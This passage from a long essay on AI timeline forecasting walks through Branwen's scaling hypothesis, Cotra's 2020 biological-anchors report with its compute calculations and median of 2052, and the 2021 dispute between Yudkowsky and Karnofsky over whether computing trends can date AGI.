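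Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* went further. The strong form of its thesis holds that once researchers have a design that can keep growing, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with prediction. He illustrated this with a network learning to predict text one character at a time. It first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. By then it has made the easy gains. Failing to match a name with the right pronoun adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its prediction error, and losing track of who is alive adds even less. To remove these last errors, the network has to learn something about grammar, people and causes.

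He admitted that this argument had never convinced him on its own, because the necessary scale might have been absurdly large. He had been highly sceptical of such claims when he first became interested in AI in 2004. GPT-3 changed his mind because it showed large gains at an affordable size, using computing that he estimated cost about $5 million.

In a footnote, Branwen also used the curve to estimate a date, an exercise he called irresponsible. He guessed that people's prediction error was half of GPT-3's. Reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which he expected in 2027 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2031 if it doubled every 6.2 months. His method uses a human test score in place of the brain's computing speed, and he guessed that score from scattered benchmarks. The method is far more sensitive to errors than Moravec's calculation, because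 a twofold change in the prediction error changes the compute required by a factor of almost 2 million.

### What the pioneers had published

Branwen wrote that in 2010 no one foresaw the next ten years except "a few diehard connectionists", people who hoped to get intelligence from networks of simple units. He named Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei.

Moravec was not a connectionist and had dismissed neural nets as a fad. Branwen was relying on his 1998 explanation of the long stall in AI and his prediction that the next 50 years would go much faster. The explanation held up well, and Moravec also foresaw roughly the decade of the breakthrough, though he was wrong about the method. Branwen estimated that AlexNet's computer cost perhaps $1,500, close to the $1,000 machines that Moravec had been waiting for.

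Legg has a better claim to having anticipated deep learning, because his 2009 forecast named both deep learning and graphics cards, although he still saw the search for algorithms as the main question. Branwen attributed a similar view to Legg's company, DeepMind. According to Branwen, DeepMind didn't build GPT-3 because it expected to build a mind piece by piece, with large networks for each piece.

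Schmidhuber, who led a laboratory in Switzerland, had published a method close to AlexNet's before AlexNet appeared. In 2010 he, Dan Cireşan and two colleagues reported a record score at reading handwritten digits, using ordinary networks with many layers. They said that all they had needed was large networks, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards, though they had shown this only for digits.

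Sutskever helped build AlexNet, and in a 2014 conference talk on translation he said that a very big network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. In the summer of 2019, between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, he said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Amodei was more careful in his 2018 post, writing that within many existing areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. There was already evidence for this, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published curves showing a similar pattern for language, speech and images in 2017.

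Sutskever and Amodei were right about the method and the cause, but they forecast only a few years ahead, based on experiments in their own field, and then ran the experiment that proved them right. Moravec and Legg committed to dates much earlier but knew less about how it would happen. None of the five predicted the method, the scale and the date together.

Branwen also chose the names afterwards. Every approach to AI has had stubborn supporters, so some group of them was bound to look prophetic. But Branwen estimated that everyone who truly believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. If that is right, a small group did remarkably well, which is hard to put down to luck alone.

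Hardware doesn't explain why GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In late 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer, Titan in Tennessee, ran at 1.76 × 10^16 FLOP/s, fast enough to do all of GPT-3's training arithmetic in about seven months. Nobody would have lent it for that purpose, as Moravec had expected, and nobody yet knew what to run on it. Sutskever said that the ideas, data and compute had not been enough without "conviction" that they would work together. A compute forecaster can attribute the eight-year delay to the time it took for prices to fall, and an insight theorist can attribute it to the time it took to learn what to run.

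### Yudkowsky's surprise

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and the next year AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the result counted against Hanson's side of their 2008 debate, because AlphaGo Zero was one simple network from one laboratory. Kokotajlo commented years later that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat specialised language programs with a standard design and a great deal of compute.

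But the results also surprised Yudkowsky. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote that he had meant his claims against Hanson only as lower bounds, but thought he must have partly forgotten this, judging from how he felt when AlphaGo, AlphaZero (DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi), GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared.

The explanation is fair, but only up to a point. Someone who says a bridge will hold at least ten tons isn't wrong if it holds a hundred. But they gave no reason to expect a hundred, so anyone planning to drive heavy lorries across it would have learned more from someone else.

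Yudkowsky was wrong to think that rapid gains would require AI to improve itself. He later acknowledged that AI had improved a great deal just by getting bigger. In 1999 he had also expected an AGI to learn while it thought, with no separate training phase.

In a written conversation in late 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that none came to mind, and that his view of the world didn't imply he should have any. He called GPT-3 "some amount of real evidence" that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and said it was also evidence that writing such text takes shallower thought than he had supposed. He credited Amodei with "something like an advance prediction".

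### A doubt from 2021

Some people who followed the results closely still doubted that larger models would become much more intelligent. The blogger nostalgebraist made the case for doubt in an unfinished draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). It sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps: more compute and data will keep lowering the loss; the loss may fall until only true randomness remains; a model that predicted all human writing that well would have most human abilities; and each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

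nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth, which is the one that matters for dates. If the important abilities lie in the last sliver of loss, reaching them might take so much compute that the curve would be useless for planning.

The main evidence was a comparison with BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On most of the tasks the two models shared, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as a version of BERT that was 500 times smaller but had received extra training on each task. So either prompting hid most of GPT-3's ability, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little. nostalgebraist pointed out that prompting is a poor test of ability. GPT-3 was trained to continue text as its writer would, mistakes included, so its output need not show everything it could do. A larger model might also score better because it was better at inferring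 from the prompt what the tester wanted.

nostalgebraist predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would take over routine work with language, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and little would come of their abstract reasoning. By November 2021 the author no longer endorsed the whole draft, partly because an overlooked paper had already shown how to test GPT models more fairly.

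Only the first half of the prediction came true. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's 2022 follow-up, reported that several companies had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that the curves had not bent. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later models have gone well beyond competition problems. But developers had also trained these models with rewards for correct answers and let them reason at length before replying, so nostalgebraist's narrower claim, that more text prediction alone would add little reasoning, was never cleanly tested.

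### Was the transformer an insight?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT are all transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017. An insight theorist can fairly object to counting these models as a victory for compute, because they depend on an idea that didn't exist until three years before GPT-3. The idea also took little compute to find. OpenAI listed the paper, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, among important results that had used modest amounts. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used about 20,000 times as much.

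Earlier networks for text were mostly recurrent. They processed one token at a time and carried a running summary forward, so each step depended on the one before, and details from far back tended to fade. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, in which every token can draw directly on all the earlier ones, with learned weights determining how much each matters. During training, the network can process every position in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips.

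Branwen replied that the transformer mostly made training more efficient, and that recurrent networks "probably would've worked" with more compute. Yudkowsky doubted that the extra compute would be small. He argued that if better methods only halve the compute needed every two or three years, someone should be able to match GPT-2 with techniques from before 2017 and about twice the compute.

Kaplan's group found that recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, which had more text before them to draw on. Researchers have since tried to measure the transformer's total gain in efficiency, which appears to grow with the size of the model. An idea like the transformer is hard to assign to either computing power or insight, because it would have been of little use on the computers of 1990, and the computers of 2020 would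 have achieved much less without it.

Nobody could have predicted from chip prices that the transformer would appear in 2017. But Vaswani's group wanted a design that could use many processors at once, and they trained their larger model in three and a half days on a machine with eight of Nvidia's newest graphics chips.

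## Cotra's 2020 report: how biological anchors produce a date

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when people could afford a computer as fast as a brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning an AI system good enough to transform the economy. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it. She did most of the work between May 2019, three months after the release of GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after the release of GPT-3 (Cotra, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022).

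Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, needed a date to decide where to give money. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that if she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive within 30 years, the organisation would have moved towards slower projects, such as working with high-school students, and talked much less about AI.

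Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. The world economy was doubling about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. To make this calculable, she considered one way it could happen. A developer would train a single large neural network, using methods like those of 2020, and then run many copies of it across the economy. She thought this "transformative model" could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, as long as it could do a wide enough range of work.

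Cotra told Filan that the older forecasts had expected AI too soon because they underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program for a brain-sized computer to run. She had also noticed that people's dates fell into two clusters. Some expected AI any day, since a computer as fast as a brain was already cheap, and others thought deep learning would never produce it and put AI perhaps 70 years away. If training takes much more computation than running the finished program, but not an impossible amount, the years in between become plausible too.

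Cotra first estimated the compute needed to train such a model with the knowledge of 2020, which is R in the inequality C(t) ≥ R(K(t)). She then projected how quickly better algorithms would lower R and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise C.

### From the brain's speed to the size of the model

Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing power from her colleague Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and imitating each signal takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. Neurons may do more calculation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much as a synapse to change the total much.

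She then estimated that the model would need ten times as much computation as the brain. A model that could do less than a person might need only a tenth of the brain's computation. But engineered products tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, and she thought neural networks were about a hundred times less efficient than brains. Together, the two adjustments give 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time.

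Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. In the neural networks of 2020, each parameter typically took part in 1 to 100 operations each time the network produced an output. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need to produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second, based on how fast people read, type and react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

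### One anchor from start to finish

A larger model needs more training data, and the length of each piece of data depends on the task. Cotra called this length the effective horizon length, or training horizon. It is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting text provides that feedback after each token, while learning to run a company might mean waiting years to see whether a decision was good.

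Her formula for the compute needed in training is

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the training horizon in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of pieces of data. Cotra chose its two constants using machine-learning theory and results from existing models. The exponent of 0.8 means that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data. (The Chinchilla results later pointed to an exponent of about 1.)

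For her medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that H lay between 17 minutes and 12 days, with a midpoint of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. The number of pieces of data is

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14,

or about two for each parameter. The training compute is then

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's own central estimate for this anchor was 3 × 10^34, about a seventh of that. She gave each input a probability distribution and combined the distributions, which doesn't produce quite the same answer as multiplying the midpoints.

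The calculation requires about 650 billion years of experience (650 trillion pieces of 8.8 hours each), nearly 50 times the age of the universe. A developer could run many copies at once, much faster than real time, but every copy would need useful data to practise on. Cotra assumed in her model that this data would exist, and acknowledged that a shortage of data or of suitable simulated environments could delay AI even after the compute became affordable.

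### Seconds, hours or years?

Cotra called the training horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any length from one second to several years plausible, and the compute required rises in direct proportion to the horizon.

Her argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the video game StarCraft for 400,000 years of game time, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, but it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that anyone would write an algorithm for this by hand, so she thought training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call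 meta-learning. Evolution did something similar for animals, but differences between two brains could affect selection only after the animals had lived for months or years. Training might need equally long trials.

Cotra tested this idea on a smaller problem, learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. She suggested that nobody had done it because it was expensive and not worth much. That explanation fits her theory, but so does the simpler explanation that researchers didn't yet know how to do it.

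Researchers could also shorten the horizon in several ways. They could reward a model immediately for steps they expect to help later. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and string them together into long chains. Skills learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones, as someone who has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, which would make the horizon very short.

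A real model would learn some skills over seconds and others over years, so its training horizon is an average. One of Cotra's sketches has ten kinds of skill, with horizons from one second to a billion seconds. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest kind, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training requires about 150,000 times as much compute. No one in 2020 had a good way to choose between those two shares.

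Cotra therefore split the possibilities into three anchors with short, medium and long horizons. She added three others based on different facts about biology.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Central estimate of training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training resembles one person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
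| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | even the evolution anchor is too low | – | 10% |

### One childhood

The lifetime anchor starts from the calculation that a brain does between birth and the age of 32, which is about a billion seconds:

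10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000 because neural networks need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. A child may also inherit a head start from evolution, such as an instinct for recognising faces, which a network would have to learn or a programmer would have to supply.

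She then adjusted the estimates because nobody had yet built a transformative model. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost around $1 million. She would have expected a rich company to have built a transformative model already if that much compute, or even a few hundred times more, had been enough. So she ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its central estimate to 10^28. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and very little from the others.

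This argument assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity, but nobody saw the chance to train GPT-3 when fast enough hardware first existed.

### The genome

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too little to specify the brain's connections, as Moravec had noted. Evolution therefore searched among short recipes for building brains, and the genome anchor assumes that AI researchers could do the same. The model would take as much compute to run as in the neural-network anchors but have only 750 million parameters to learn, so it would need much less data. Its horizon would be long, one to 32 years, because it would be learning what evolution encoded in the genome.

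Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at a time, instead of the usual 1 to 100, and designing a model that worked this way would require much more knowledge of how brains develop. She took the anchor more seriously as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

Even then, the video-game example counted against it. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. If a model with 750 million parameters could be trained to learn new games quickly with one hour of play per parameter, the training would have cost $2 million to $3 million in 2020. Researchers had made various attempts at this kind of learning, and it seemed unlikely that all of them would have failed if it cost so little.

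### All of evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she reasoned, the typical ancestor was tiny, so she used modern nematodes, a very numerous group of small worms, as a model. She assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment and that each did 10,000 FLOP/s:

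10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Today's 7 billion people would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25, but there have been that many people for only a moment of evolutionary time. The total is a hundredth of the 10^43 operations that Yudkowsky had seen someone calculate around 2006. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's figure as 10^45, which is 10,000 times too high.)

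Cotra said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others. She could have lowered the figure because a programmer would have advantages over natural selection. The number of worms in nature depends on how much food there is, but a programmer could use a much smaller population. Animals also often live or die by luck, while an artificial test could measure ability more cleanly. But the total also leaves out a good deal, such as any computation that happened before neurons evolved, so she treated the omissions as offsetting the advantages and did not lower the figure.

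She gave a 10% chance that even this much compute would not be enough with the methods of 2020. She could see a case for 25% but not for 50%, because networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less compute than evolution used. She estimated that AlphaStar's training used about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution.

### Weighing the anchors against each other

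Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as the cautious default. It assumes a model about ten times larger than the brain, training that works much as it did in 2020, and no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough, though she could understand someone choosing a figure closer to a third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected a few shortcuts to work.

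Cotra offered one check on the whole approach. By her figures, the largest networks of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing obviously wrong with that. The check is weak because there is no agreed way to compare GPT-3's abilities with a bee's.

Cotra took a weighted average of the six anchors' distributions to get a single distribution for the compute required. It covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. David Roodman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had objected to this method when he reviewed an early draft in April 2020. Another writer later summarised his review in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Roodman argued that all the anchors measure the same quantity and that averaging them ignores the contradictions between them. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one thing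 is to multiply their distributions.

Averaging the anchors' distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose one anchor's distribution is centered on 10^31 FLOP and another's on 10^41, and both are bell-shaped and equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Averaging them gives two peaks, one at each figure. Multiplying them gives a single peak at 10^36, a value that is unlikely under both anchors. Roodman admitted that this looked odd, but he cared less about the formula than about getting Cotra to reconcile the anchors.

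Readers replied that the anchors are rival accounts of what the first transformative model will be like. The model can't have both a short horizon and a long one, so the anchors shouldn't be multiplied together. They were right about the mathematics. If a patient has either a cold or pneumonia, a doctor shouldn't predict a recovery time halfway between the two.

Roodman's own proposal, a single model with two levels of training, was more useful. In animals, evolution shapes the brain over many generations, and each animal then learns during its life. In AI, researchers try many designs and train a network to test each one. Cotra calculated the cost of one training run and assumed that researchers would have two to five years to work out how to do it. Roodman's model would have included the cost of their failed attempts, which Moravec had also left out when Hanson questioned him in 1998.

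Mixing the anchors made little difference to the date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the model's estimates.

### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms

Cotra used three trends to work out when anyone could afford this much compute.

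The first was the price of hardware. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which she considered optimistic, and expected the amount to double every two and a half years. That gives 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She thought progress would level off after about six more orders of magnitude, at 10^24 FLOP per dollar.

Cotra expected spending to grow even faster. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, about 200 times Branwen's estimate for GPT-3. Her conservative figure was $300 million. After that, the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this ceiling on what governments had spent on huge undertakings such as the Manhattan Project.

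The third trend was algorithmic progress, for which she had the least evidence. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained well-known image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019. The most efficient network from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

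Cotra chose slower rates, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that hundreds of researchers had been competing to improve scores on narrow image-recognition tests, but no one could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, because no one had ever trained one. Progress might also depend on solving several separate problems, such as vision and movement. She admitted that this adjustment left "massive room for judgment" and that, of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

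Halving the compute required every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000 over 20 years, while halving it every two years reduces it by a factor of about 1,000. Cotra also capped the total reduction, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the trends meet the requirement. In 2044, 19 years after 2025, chips have gone through 7.6 doublings and a dollar buys 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling. If the American economy was worth $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, as Cotra assumed, 1% of it is about $430 billion. The largest possible training run is therefore

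7.8 × 10^19 × 4.3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

By then, better algorithms have cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31, so someone can just afford it. The table gives the same calculation for all six anchors, assuming each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction | Central estimate affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
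| Lifetime | 3.5 years | about 100-fold | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | about 100-fold | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors give estimates that differ by a factor of 10 trillion, but their dates are only 50 years apart. As in the earlier forecasts, an error in the estimate of required compute changes the date fairly little. If the medium-horizon figure were 2 × 10^35, as the product of the midpoints suggests, its date would move from 2044 to 2050.

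An error in a growth rate is more serious because it compounds every year. A 2022 review, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, noted that Cotra had put most of her effort into the compute required and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending.

### Median 2052

To get a probability for a given year, the model calculates the share of each anchor's distribution that is affordable by then, multiplies it by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. In the simplified calculation, half of the medium-horizon distribution is affordable in 2044, so that anchor contributes half of 30%, or 15 percentage points. The total rises slowly because each distribution is very wide.

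Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the full model's probability of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and gave about a 15% chance by 2036. The probability could not exceed 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low.

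Strictly, these are the chances that someone will be able to afford the compute for one particular method. Cotra used them as a stand-in for the chances that transformative AI will have arrived, but thought they were probably too high in the near term and too low in the long term. In the near term, regulation, a lack of data or some obstacle she hadn't thought of could cause delays even after the compute became available. Over decades, researchers would be likely to find some other way to build transformative AI, and a collection of specialised systems might have the same effect before any single model could.

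Karnofsky later defended the method on similar grounds, arguing in an essay that it "is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines". In his earlier Cold Takes summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of but saw its complexity and many assumptions as drawbacks.

When Cotra released the draft in September 2020, in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the graphs widely. She also published the spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers. One enthusiastic reviewer compared the framework to climate scientists' models and thought everyone should derive their dates from some version of it. For example, someone who believed that data mattered more than compute could raise the compute requirement and have it fall as data became easier to collect.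 The reviewer thought Cotra's own estimate of the compute required was much too high, and worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected.

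## The 2021 dispute: can computing trends date AGI at all?

Cotra had published her spreadsheet so that readers who disagreed with her numbers could enter their own. In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", arguing that nobody could date AGI from facts about biology, whatever numbers they used.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a series of imaginary conversations. He argues with Moravec in 1988, with a stranger on the internet in 2006, and in 2020 with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky invented the concessions that Moravec and OpenPhil make. At one point OpenPhil says the model fits past events very well, and Yudkowsky asks how. In place of OpenPhil's answer, Yudkowsky wrote that he "cannot predict what they will say here". The report's defenders answered in the comments, and Karnofsky published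 a long reply before the end of the month.

### Hardware, knowledge and research labour

Yudkowsky's main argument was that, in the inequality C(t) ≥ R(K(t)), forecasters can graph the available hardware, C, but not the growth of knowledge, K, or the hardware that AGI needs at each level of knowledge, R. He compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. Moravec could estimate how many operations a retina performs, but he needed to know how much hardware AGI would require given what researchers knew at the time.

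He agreed that available hardware was rising and the hardware required for AGI was falling, so there would eventually be enough. He thought this was sufficient to predict that AGI would arrive at some point, but not when. In his view, people can almost never date a new invention more than about two years ahead, and often not even then. He wrote that two years before the first aeroplane flew, people were saying that flight was fifty years away.

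In the most popular reply, Shulman pointed out that the compute used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few orders. Hardware therefore probably explained more of the progress. It also helped to produce better software, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and adopt methods that work only on a large scale. He thought forecasters should also consider labour and time, but should pay most attention to compute because it changes the most.

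He also thought hardware trends could narrow down the date of AGI without fixing it. Spending on compute was rising so quickly that, over the next decade or so, training runs would grow much of the way from their 2021 size to one that should be more than enough for AGI. Forecasters should therefore put a lot of probability on those years, and less on each later year if chips stop improving and budgets stop growing.

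Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the amount of research labour determines how fast knowledge grows, not how much has accumulated. If the same thousand people work for twenty years, they may discover a great deal even though the amount of labour stays constant. So slow growth in research labour doesn't show that the field's discoveries mattered less than its computers.

Shulman accepted that when compute and labour rise together, it is impossible to tell from their growth alone which contributed more. He relied on other evidence, such as tests of old programs on new computers and periods when hardware changed abruptly, as it did when clock speeds stopped rising. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives his view some support. It attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding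 and oil exploration to computing power. Steady gains in these fields required exponential increases in computing power.

These figures don't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, though. Weather forecasters already had working programs that gave better results on faster machines. His claim was about a task that no existing program could do, where the compute required depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

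### Would 20 watts do as well?

Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from computation to forecasting it from energy use. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He asked why operations per second should be a better guide. People reject the energy comparison because they know that neurons pump ions while chips switch transistors. They know much less about how a brain uses its computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use its own. He thought that if they knew more, they would find the computation comparison just as silly.

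In his 2022 review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that can travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a ship must be as big as the moon, or about 350,000 metres across. The largest ship of 1858, the *Great Eastern*, was about 200 metres long. Ships must therefore become 1,750 times larger, which takes 10.8 doublings. If their size doubles every 18 years, the date is

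1858 + 10.8 × 18 ≈ 2052,

the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander chose the numbers to make it come out that way.

Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts met the conditions he thought computation met. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show roughly insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power, and start recognising speech and images just as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available.

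This is a good answer to the Victorian scientist, because bigger ships never came closer to leaving the atmosphere, whereas bigger neural networks had become more capable. But the scaling laws only compare networks with each other, and don't show that a network matches a brain when it does as much computation. The evidence for that was no better than Cotra's comparison between the networks of 2020 and bees. Karnofsky therefore had good reason to track AI's progress by computation, but much weaker reason to use the brain's computation as the target.

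Alexander was less troubled by this, partly because of a table by Christiano that compared natural objects with their artificial equivalents. Nature usually did better, but only by a finite amount, which a forecaster could include in the margin of error. The margin would have to be wide, since the estimates ranged over five orders of magnitude, or roughly twenty years of progress if chips and algorithms improve at the rates Cotra assumed. He also admitted that such ratios change over time, as solar panels had compared far worse with plants a few decades earlier.

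### Is the estimate bound to be too high?

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's estimate was predictably too high, because as knowledge accumulates, people keep finding ways to do things with less computation. After the stranger on the internet estimated that repeating evolution would take 10^43 operations, researchers learned to train large networks by gradient descent, which by Yudkowsky's reckoning cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude.

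He expected the same to happen to Cotra's calculation, in which developers train a network of 300 trillion parameters with the methods of 2020. Her model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every few years, but he thought this only made the same method more efficient, whereas researchers would switch to a different method that used computation differently. One possible change he mentioned was "mixture of experts", in which developers divide a network into smaller parts and train them separately. He didn't expect it to succeed, and said he would have kept quiet about it if he had, because he didn't want to help anyone build AGI sooner.

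For readers who insisted on using biology, he suggested two anchors, the computation evolution used to produce brains and the computation a single brain uses. As people learn more, the computation needed for AGI moves from the first towards the second. Gradient descent had already moved it a long way, and he saw no reason for it to stop there. He didn't believe in this method himself, but thought it would give people who did a slightly better answer.

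Karnofsky thought the report already allowed for all this. In his essay on bounding AI timelines, he agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation assumed. He expected many narrower systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually take over more kinds of work, with no single enormous training run. But he argued that if someone could afford the brute-force method by a certain year, somebody would probably have succeeded by then, using that method or a cheaper one. He therefore took the report to give a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI is likely to have arrived rather than the most likely date of its arrival.

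He used it to set rough limits on his own probabilities. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate as a 60% to 65% chance of arrival by then. He lowered this to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He gave a chance of at least 10% by 2036 and about two in three by 2100. For 2060, he could sympathise with anyone who said between 25% and 75%. That range is wide, so even with the bound, the estimate depended mostly on judgement.

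An upper bound is useful only if the compute-intensive method would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that if GPT-3's design were scaled up to the size of a brain, its prediction error would stop falling not far beyond GPT-3's level.

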